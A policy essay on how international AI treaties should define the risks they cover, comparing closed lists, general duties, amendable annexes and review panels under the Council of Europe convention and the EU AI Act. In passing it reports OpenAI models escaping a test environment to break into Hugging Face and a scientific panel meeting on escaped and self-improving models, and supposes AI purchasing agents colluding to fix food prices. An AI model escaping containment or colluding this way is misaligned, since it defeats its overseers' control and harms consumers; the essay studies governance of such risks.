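Suppose one treaty obliges each state to "address serious risks from advanced AI", and another obliges it to have an independent team test every frontier model, before release, for the ability to help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen. A company then releases a model that no outsider has tested. Under the second treaty, other governments need only the release date and the missing test report to show a breach. Under the first, the state can reply that it thought the company's internal review was enough, and its critics would have to prove that no reasonable government could think so.

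Named categories also help companies. A developer that must test whether its model could help someone work with pathogens knows to hire virologists. If the agreement only requires tests for "serious risks", the developer has to guess what a regulator will later say it should have looked for. A cautious developer might test for twenty dangers and a careless one for two, and both could claim to have complied.

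Governments can also use each other's results if they test for the same thing. If Britain tests whether a model can help someone work with pathogens, Japan can repeat the test as a check, or rely on the British result and spend its money elsewhere. Governments would need a shared method as well as a shared name for the risk. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) note in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that changing the prompts in a test can significantly change how well a model does.

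Scholefield and her co-authors also describe a proposal by Luca Righetti, who studies AI evaluations. Righetti would start from a result that would convince any government to step in, such as one from a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help, and work backwards to a practical test. This only works if someone has first specified which danger the test is for.

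A narrow agreement needs fewer inspectors. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected that international rules could focus on 5 to 10 of the largest companies, because only a few could afford a frontier training run, and only once or twice a year. Inspectors would then have at most 20 runs a year to watch. The estimate assumes that progress keeps depending on ever larger runs, and Belfield accepts that his proposals are much less appealing if it doesn't.

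### The Framework Convention

Article 2 of the Framework Convention defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce results, such as forecasts, text or decisions, that can affect the physical or digital world. The drafters took this wording from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The definition covers both frontier models and small programs that rank job applicants. It doesn't depend on computation or on how a model compares with its rivals, so it should age much better than the EU's threshold.

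The parties must adopt or maintain measures on human dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. They must also protect democratic institutions and public debate. In its explanatory report on the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) describes the principles as deliberately general, so that states can apply them flexibly as circumstances change. The drafters knew that AI would bring challenges they could not yet foresee.

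This breadth has advantages. "Individual autonomy" could cover emotional dependence on chatbots, and "dignity" and "privacy" could cover sexualised images, whatever the size of the model. The Council of Europe adopted the text in May 2024, 19 months before the Grok scandal exposed the gap in the EU's closed list of bans.

Article 16, which contains the main duty on risk, requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems by considering their effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must take account of how severe and likely the effects are, continue throughout a system's life, and include monitoring and documentation.

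The convention's exemptions are wide. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although it must still respect international law, and national defence is outside the convention. Research on systems not yet available for use is mostly exempt too, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. For private companies, a state can either apply the convention's principles directly, as Norway has chosen to, or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine has. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* calls such exemptions the usual compromise needed to satisfy several nations at once.

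The convention is not yet in force. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, the EU's of 15 May. The convention needs four more ratifications and would take effect three to four months after the last of them. Even if all four came in December 2026, it would not take effect until 1 April 2027. The United States has signed but not ratified. China took no part in the negotiations and has not signed. It could join only after the convention takes effect, and only if every party agreed to invite it.

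### A dangerous model under the convention

Suppose the convention is in force, and officials in a member country learn that a local company is about to release a model that can help a novice grow a pathogen.

| Matter | What the state must do | What it need not do |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing the risk | Have measures to assess and mitigate it | Pass a new law, if existing or voluntary measures are appropriate |
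| Testing | Require tests before first use, "where appropriate" | Require a test for help with pathogens, or bring in outside testers |
| Release | Assess whether to ban or suspend uses it considers incompatible with human rights | Stop the release, if it decides that another measure is enough |
| Other governments | Exchange relevant information, "as appropriate" | Let foreign inspectors examine the model |
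| Accountability | Set up independent oversight at home, and report to the other parties within two years of joining | Submit to an international court |

An epidemic would threaten the right to life, so a government that knew about the model and did nothing would breach its duties. But a government that asked the company for a voluntary pledge could say that it had addressed the risk, since the Council of Europe accepts voluntary measures for the private sector. Parties that disagreed could raise the matter at a conference or negotiate, but nobody would have the power to decide who was right.

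The state would have to do even less if the company kept the model in its laboratory. The research exemption would probably apply, although the duty to exchange information explicitly covers risks that arise in research. If the company used the model to design its successor, lawyers could argue over whether the original model was already "available for use".

The convention does not clearly cover the purchasing agents that fix food prices either. According to the explanatory report, it does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI. A lawyer could argue that higher food prices affect people's right to an adequate standard of living, which another treaty protects. Even if that argument succeeded, the state could point to its existing competition law, because the convention requires it to "adopt or maintain" measures and it may not need new ones. A treaty that doesn't list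 dangers still has to specify what it protects, and that description may also fail to cover a danger that emerges later.

### What the United States and China might sign

The United States and China develop most of the leading models, so an agreement without them would leave out the companies that matter most. One argument for a short list is that these two governments will not accept a longer one. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), names four dangers that "nobody disputes": cyber escalation, help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and autonomous systems their operators cannot reliably control. It draws on a report by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank whose president, Sundeep Waslekar, wants international thresholds to cover only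 these four.

The most direct evidence comes from May 2026, when the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. This is narrower than the list of four, because it covers misuse by outsiders, which both governments fear, but not loss of control or anything the two governments might do themselves. Bessent was also describing a plan, and he spoke for only one side.

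In an earlier and narrower example, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They could agree because the subject was specific and neither country had to let the other inspect its laboratories.

GCSP also points to similar rules in each country. A Chinese framework from the standards committee TC260 has a special tier for advanced systems trained with about 10²⁶ FLOP, and a bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress proposes a comparable threshold. The Shanghai AI Lab requires tests for extreme risks before release. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release, but his order centres on cybersecurity and rejects mandatory licensing. Two governments can worry about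 the same danger at home and still refuse treaty obligations to address it.

Manipulation looks like the weakest of the four. The two governments would struggle to define it because each regards some of the other's public messaging as propaganda. It is also absent from both of the main declarations of autumn 2026.

Those declarations also cast doubt on the idea that brevity is enough to attract signatures. Neither the United States nor China signed the Call for Control, which describes a single danger in detail, or the Paris Declaration, which gives priority to only a few. Both signed the generic New Delhi declaration, and the United States signed the Framework Convention. Vague texts evidently attract signatures as well, perhaps because they require so little.

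A longer list would still make a binding agreement harder to reach. Each extra danger gives some government or industry a reason to object, and the American administration has shown little interest in treating bias or environmental damage as AI safety problems. If the United States refused to sign because those were added, the treaty's pathogen tests wouldn't cover American models either. The evidence supports a short list as the most likely route to an agreement between the two powers, but it doesn't show that they are close to one.

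### Waiting, limiting capability, or widening the list

Some people oppose even a short list because they think it is too early for new rules. Dickinson is the clearest example, although he writes about domestic law and wants new rules to be rare even after a technology matures. He argues that regulators cannot gather the scattered, changing information they would need, so they end up "codifying answers before the questions have even stabilized". Large technology companies then help write the rules and use them to keep out competitors. That could happen with a list of tests if the companies that already employed the specialists also advised governments on what to require.

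The general law that Dickinson prefers can stay general because courts fill in the detail case by case and can order somebody to pay. The Framework Convention is also general, but it has no such court. It does require states to provide remedies for human rights violations, which could help a rejected job applicant but would do little for people at risk from a model that has not yet hurt anyone.

Negotiators who wait for more evidence before naming categories also need to decide when to stop waiting. Researchers already have enough evidence about cyberattacks to justify testing for them, and they may not resolve their remaining doubts about loss of control until after systems that could cause it exist.

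Others would rather limit capability itself, so that nobody has to predict which danger comes next. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4, and any further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. The reasoning is that a superintelligence could kill everybody and nobody knows when further progress would produce one, so states must stop well short of it. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance and hand over their training code. An international agency could pause such a run if it noticed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", without needing a list of them.

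A cap on training compute deals with unforeseen dangers from large models better than any list could. But governments would then dispute where to set the threshold instead of which dangers to list. In the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, thresholds for regulation range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. A cap also does nothing about harm from small models, since MIRI would leave runs below 10²² FLOP unsupervised. And it requires far more of governments than testing does. An administration that rejects compulsory licensing is unlikely to accept a ban on training new frontier models.

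A third group wants a longer list that includes harms people already suffer as well as catastrophic dangers, some of which are still forecasts. The Center for Democracy and Technology opposed dropping discrimination from the EU Code's mandatory risks, and Segun, Adams and their co-authors want African concerns on the safety agenda.

The Framework Convention partly meets this demand. Discrimination and privacy have their own articles, but health, the environment and employment appear only in the preamble, as wider risks that the convention encourages states to consider.

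Adding categories to an agreement need not make it vaguer. Testers can measure bias more easily than uplift, so a treaty could set precise duties on it. The same is not true of job losses, because no pre-release test can predict how many clerks will lose their work. Scholefield and colleagues leave labour markets, the environment and global inequality out of their review because the proposals they discuss, such as model audits, do not directly apply to these issues. Bias has a good claim to be listed on the merits, and the main argument against including it is that the United States might not sign.

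### Comparing the two errors

A closed list can miss a later danger, and a general duty can fail to stop a danger that everybody already knows about. Let *K* be the expected harm from dangers known when states sign, and *N* the expected harm from dangers that appear later. Suppose that a named duty would prevent a share *a* of the known harm and none of the later harm, and that a general duty would prevent a share *b* of both. The list then prevents more harm if:

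a × K > b × (K + N)

which is the same as:

N / K < a / b − 1

Suppose a list of named duties prevented 40 per cent of the known harm and a general duty prevented 5 per cent of all harm. The list would be better unless later dangers were more than seven times as harmful as the known ones. If the general duty prevented 20 per cent, it would be better than the list once later dangers were more harmful than the known ones. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the comparison shows why it isn't enough to argue that the worst dangers are still unknown. A general duty covers those dangers on paper but prevents them only as far as somebody can enforce it.

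Under the Framework Convention, *b* is probably low, because each state decides which measures are appropriate and which uses are unacceptable. An inspectorate or a court with power over the parties could raise *b*. Inspectors back the general ban on chemical weapons, for instance, but not the one on biological weapons.

The formula favors lists by assuming that naming some dangers does not make the others worse. Later harm might increase if a developer could use a closed list to refuse testers access, or if a government treated clean results on three dangers as proof of safety.

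Vague duties can also be hard to change. Adding a compulsory pathogen test to the Framework Convention itself would require the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers to approve an amendment and every party to accept it. A single government could block the change, just as it could block a new entry on a list. The parties could negotiate a separate agreement instead, but they would have to settle the question that the general wording let them avoid.

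## How can an agreement name today's dangers and admit later ones?

Drafters can name CBRN, cyber and loss-of-control risks, attach precise tests to each, and still give somebody the power to deal with unnamed dangers, so they do not have to choose between a closed list and a general duty. Several existing legal devices allow this, and negotiators can combine them. The devices differ in who decides that a new danger counts, how long the decision takes, and how easily a reluctant government or company can delay it.

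### An open list with a residual clause

The simplest way to cover later dangers is to add a few words to the list of current ones. An article might require states to test for "serious risks from advanced AI, including" the three named dangers, or end the list with "and any other risk of comparable severity." These words take effect with the treaty and need no later vote, so testers can start testing for a new danger the day somebody reports it.

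Somebody still has to decide whether the new danger qualifies, and judges can read "including" narrowly, as the International Court of Justice has done. The glossary of the EU Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* guards against this by defining "including" as introducing "a non-exhaustive set" that readers must treat as a minimum. A treaty could copy that definition. It could also state its purpose and require readers to interpret every article in light of it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends such purpose clauses but acknowledges that there is little evidence on whether they work.

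Under the Code, companies should also project current trends in research and adoption when they look for risks. If purchasing agents spread from 50 shops to 5,000 in a year, a company should ask, before the agents dominate the market, what they might do together.

None of this prevents arguments about scope, which tend to start after something has gone wrong and arise even over dangers that a list seems to name. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape a test environment. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argued that companies had to report that incident under the Act but may not have to report future ones. A treaty could limit the harm from such disputes by requiring developers to give testers access before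 arguing about the category.

### A general ban with a separate list for inspectors

An AI agreement could follow the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans every chemical weapon and uses its schedules, or lists of chemicals, mainly to direct routine inspections. The agreement would prohibit the release of any model that a developer should expect to cause serious harm, and would separately list the tests that inspectors run on every model. If that list became outdated, inspections would be weaker, but the prohibition would still apply.

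Scholefield and colleagues' proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty comes close to this. States would oversee all development above a compute threshold, and auditors would examine the models, the developer's information security and its governance. An international network of safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable, whatever they were. Because auditors would examine every covered model, nobody would have to amend the treaty before acting on an unlisted danger.

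Much would depend on the network's judgement, and a government whose leading company had just had to stop work would probably contest it. Auditors could also miss the danger because, as Scholefield and colleagues accept, nobody can anticipate every way AI could cause harm. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, two of the researchers whose proposals they review, would require developers to provide positive evidence that a model is safe. Uncertainty would then count against the developer, but a developer can't provide evidence about a danger nobody has imagined. And a harmful model below the compute threshold wouldn't be audited at all.

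### An annex that officials can amend

The AI Act lets the Commission change some of its lists and numbers by delegated act. Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts chosen by the member states, adopts the act, and notifies the European Parliament and the Council. Either can block the act within three months or extend that period by another three. No national parliament has to ratify the change, so it can enter into force within about six months of adoption.

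Under Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, the European Commission "shall" amend the compute threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and can also add benchmarks and indicators. Although "shall" implies a duty, the Commission itself judges when a change is necessary. It also cannot use Article 97 to amend Article 3, which defines systemic risk. The Commission could therefore lower the threshold next year, but it could not drop the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, which is the part of the definition most likely to exclude a new danger.

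Under *Article 7*, the Commission can also add uses to Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, but only if they belong to one of the areas already in the annex and pose at least as much risk as the uses already there. The annex has eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. A new kind of hiring tool would fall under employment, but supermarket purchasing agents do not clearly belong to any area. Adding a ninth area would take new legislation. So would any change to the list of banned practices, which is why the ban on intimate images had to go through Parliament and the Council.

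The draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also makes some changes easier than others. Under *Article XIV*, the new agency's secretariat can change definitions and methods if a majority of its Executive Council agrees. The secretariat could presumably reduce the 16-chip limit this way. Changing the purpose of an article takes a full amendment. A third of the parties must support considering the amendment, and a single party can defeat it. If the Executive Council recommends the amendment, parties that don't respond within 90 days are treated as consenting.

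This arrangement suits a treaty whose single purpose is to prevent superintelligence, because the parties mainly need to update numbers. It would not help with price-fixing agents, because a duty to test for collusion would serve a different purpose, so one government could block it.

Proposals differ on how often to use such powers. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil want states to review the compute threshold at least once a year. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. The EU's record suggests that even a yearly review may be ambitious.

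### A framework treaty with later protocols

States can also agree on general aims in a framework convention and add detailed agreements, called protocols, later. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, describe this as a two-step process in which protocols specify duties that the main treaty leaves vague. States can address a new danger with a new protocol, which binds only the states that join it.

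A framework convention can easily stall before states agree on the protocols that would add specific duties. Villalobos and Maas warn that many such conventions have been ineffective. They recommend a hybrid treaty that has a wide scope but imposes specific duties from the start where states already agree. CBRN testing would be an obvious candidate for those duties, and later protocols could cover other dangers.

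Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, offer a fuller design for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. They would adopt the framework quickly, together with a protocol on global safety and security. The protocol might sort AI into tiers:

- Low-risk AI would need no international rules.
- Higher-risk AI would need a licence based on common safety standards.
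- Developers could build and run very high-risk AI only in a joint international laboratory.
- Nobody could develop AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safeguards existed.

The tiers depend on how severe a risk is, so a danger can move into a stricter tier without being named in the treaty, but somebody has to place it there. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest a political council, a scientific commission, a standards agency and a body to settle disputes. If the scientists thought price-fixing agents needed a licence and the politicians did not, the outcome would depend on how the protocol divided power between them.

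Cass-Beggs and colleagues focus on weapons and loss of control, but mention that widespread automation could make societies vulnerable to a sudden collapse. They list manipulation, concentration and military AI as possible subjects for other protocols. Each protocol would require new negotiations, and a government could join the framework and ignore every protocol it disliked.

### A panel that can raise the alarm

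Scientists often notice a danger before diplomats do, so an agreement can let a scientific body start a review. The AI Act has a panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. Under *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The panel must give reasons. The European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) also requires the votes of at least a simple majority of the members, which is 31 on a full panel.

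After an alert, the Commission may demand information or investigate further, but Article 90 does not oblige it to. An alert also concerns a particular model rather than a gap in a list of risks. If different companies' agents fixed prices together, the panel could send an alert about each model involved, but Article 90 would not require anyone to consider adding collusion to the Code.

The panel can also influence officials informally. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting on models that had escaped control, whether people can still monitor new models, and AI that improves itself. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* records that the panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic.

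Some of its members helped to shape today's categories, and the European Commission's list of members includes Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, two of the Code's drafters. They know better than most where the gaps are, but a treaty panel might notice more if it also included people who had no part in writing the categories.

### The EU's first scheduled review

A timetable can force officials to review a list even when nobody has raised an alarm. Article 112 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to assess the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year. The Commission published its first assessment, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), on 20 May 2026, more than nine months late.

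The Commission consulted member states, received 547 responses to a public consultation, and sorted 3,791 AI incidents from an OECD database. It examined about 30 per cent of these incidents more closely, and identified a potential gap in the law on AI that generates child abuse material or non-consensual intimate images.

But negotiators had agreed on 7 May to ban these systems, 13 days before the assessment came out. All the incidents happened before June 2025, at least six months before the Grok scandal, and several respondents had raised the problem in the consultation that ended that July.

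Most member states saw no need to change either list. They argued that the bans had applied only since February 2025, that nobody could enforce them yet, and that there was too little experience to judge them. This is a reasonable argument against rewriting the existing bans but a weak one against adding a danger they omit, because enforcing them would produce little evidence about dangers they don't cover.

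The European Commission handled AI companions and therapy chatbots similarly. It found that most therapy chatbots did not fit any listed high-risk use, and that existing bans might cover the most harmful ones. It decided to monitor both and collect more evidence in the coming years. Under Article 7, the Commission cannot add a use to the high-risk list just because it is new or the public is concerned about it.

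*The Governance Misspecification Problem* warns that agencies often treat periodic reviews as box-ticking, but adds that they often work well outside the United States. The EU's first attempt was better than box-ticking because it identified the right gap, but it came too late to influence the decision.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date would force governments to decide whether to keep each category. A category would lapse after, say, five years unless the parties renewed it, so nobody could leave an outdated entry in place through inattention. The AI Act sets no expiry date for any of its categories. Its nearest equivalent is a time limit on most of the Commission's amending powers, which run for five years from August 2024. They renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the period ends.

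Keeping risk categories in force by default is probably wise. If renewal required consensus, one government could end all CBRN testing by withholding its vote. Even under majority voting, a category could lapse because the parties were deadlocked over something else. Expiry dates suit thresholds and test methods better than risk categories, because a test of whether a model can help with pathogens may be obsolete in three years while the danger remains.

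The Act's yearly review lasts only as long as the Commission's amending powers. If Parliament or the Council refused to extend those powers in 2029, the EU would lose both the yearly search for gaps and the quickest way to close some of them.

### A danger documented in March 2028

Suppose that on 1 March 2028 a university publishes evidence that AI purchasing agents from several companies are keeping food prices high. The agents run on frontier models, so the only question is whether the treaty's list covers the danger. The time for each step in the table comes from a procedure that governments, courts or companies already use.

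| Type of list | Step | Time, and where it comes from | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | A government proposes an amendment | 7 months, as after the Salisbury poisoning | October 2028 |
| Closed | Negotiators agree on a text | 8 months, as with the EU's Digital Omnibus | June 2029 |
| Closed | The first party ratifies | 20 months, as with the Council of Europe's AI convention | February 2031 |
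| Open | Officials question the companies | 4 months, as after the Hugging Face break-in | July 2028 |
| Open | A company reviews its own safety procedures | At most 12 months, as under the EU Code | By March 2029 |
| Open | A court settles a dispute over the clause | 46 months, as in the San Juan River case | May 2032 |
| Amendable annex | A government proposes a new entry | 7 months, as after the Salisbury poisoning | October 2028 |
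| Amendable annex | The parties vote for it | 13 months, as with the Novichok agents | November 2029 |
| Amendable annex | The entry takes effect | 6 months, as with the Novichok agents | June 2030 |

If the agreement's list of risks is closed, developers can refuse tests for collusion until an amendment adding it binds their governments. In February 2031 only one government would have ratified that amendment, so it would still bind no government if it needed every party's consent.

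With an open list, the duty exists from the first day, and the main delay is getting somebody to act on it. If the companies cooperate, testers could be running simulated markets by autumn 2028. If a company insists that collusion is not a "serious risk" and the treaty lets it withhold access during the dispute, the case could last until 2032.

Adding a danger to the amendable annex takes 27 months, but the new entry then binds every party and leaves little room for dispute. By then the danger may have spread to models trained with less computation. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the computation needed for the same ability falls about twelvefold in 27 months. An agent that needed a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in March 2028 could, 27 months later, run on one trained with about 8 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU's present threshold.

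An open list therefore works well with an amendable annex. The list's residual clause lets testers start in 2028, and the annex removes the company's main defence in 2030, two years before a court might have.

These dates are probably optimistic, since price-fixing is less alarming than a poisoning and treaty negotiators tend to be slower than the EU.

The EU's timetable could be slower than the annex in the table. The Commission must report by 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, on whether Annex III needs new areas. Its first yearly assessment appeared ten months after the public consultation closed. If it worked at the same pace in 2028, a study published that March would come too late for that year's report, and the next report is due in 2032. The Commission could propose legislation in between, but nothing in the timetable would prompt it to.

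### Getting somebody to use the power

A power to amend has little effect if nobody uses it, as the EU's unchanged compute threshold shows. Drafters can instead have a numerical threshold change every year by a formula unless the parties vote to stop it. They would first have to agree whether the threshold should fall, to keep covering models of a given ability, or rise as the largest models grow.

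No formula can update a list of dangers, but an agreement could require a vote on adding new ones. If the scientific panel or a handful of governments reported an unlisted danger, the deciding body would have to vote within six months on whether to add it, and publish its reasons. It could still refuse, but critics could check its reasons against later evidence.

### Consent and deletion

Governments may not want to be bound by categories they never accepted. Under the draft treaty, a majority of the Executive Council could change a definition even if a state voted against it. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, according to Uuk, and the EU backs the Finnish and Norwegian call for a monitoring body. Either body might one day hold such a power, though the United States would probably resist granting it.

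An agreement could let a state opt out of a new category within 90 days. No state would then be bound without its consent, but companies could move their work to states that had opted out. Or the agreement could limit what a majority may add, much as Article 7 of the EU AI Act limits what the Commission may add to the list of high-risk uses. EU legislators could give the Commission that power partly because every addition has to resemble something they had already approved, but this requirement also keeps out unfamiliar dangers.

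A better compromise might be to let a majority add dangers to the list that states must test for and share results on, but to require each state's own consent to any duty to restrict or withdraw models. Testing costs much less than a ban, and it would supply the evidence that governments say they need before going further. Some governments would still object to foreign testers, even if the tests led to no restrictions.

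A body that can easily add a category may also be able to delete one easily. The European Commission can remove a high-risk use from Annex III of the AI Act, but it must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not lower overall protection. The Digital Omnibus also gives the Commission a new power to limit some of the Act's duties where product safety laws provide equivalent protection. Governments and companies will press officials to use such powers to lighten the rules as well as to extend them. Raising the compute threshold would also narrow the rules, because it would release models from testing.

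Treaty drafters could require a larger majority to delete a category than to add one. If that majority were too large, the list would only grow, much as cannabis stayed on the strictest drug schedule for 59 years. A requirement to publish evidence, like the one for Annex III, seems a better safeguard than a near-veto, since it makes removing a useful category harder without blocking the removal of an obsolete one.

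### Who looks for unlisted dangers?

People can also ignore a residual clause because nobody is responsible for applying it. The EU panel's early work shows how easily this could happen. The Commission recruited some members for their expertise in "emergent systemic risks", but the panel is starting with evaluation methods, socio-technical risks and the Code's four mandatory risks (cyber, manipulation, CBRN and loss of control). Other risks could still be taken up, since members can suggest topics and the Act's advisory forum has discussed working on AI companions or AI agents.

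The Code requires companies to include "open-ended testing" in their evaluations to find unexpected behaviour, but companies do this testing while analysing a risk they have already identified. A tester checking whether agents obey a stop command might notice them coordinating prices, but only if the test happened to include a market.

The Code's drafters also asked the Commission to review its safety chapter regularly, perhaps every two years, and to allow emergency updates in rare cases. Regular reviews would set a fixed time to consider unlisted dangers, but somebody would need to have studied them by then. A treaty could give that work to a named office and reserve part of the testing budget for it. If an inspectorate had 60 testers and reserved a tenth of their time, that would equal six people working full-time on unlisted dangers. The office could report each year how many tests it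 had run for these dangers and what it had found.
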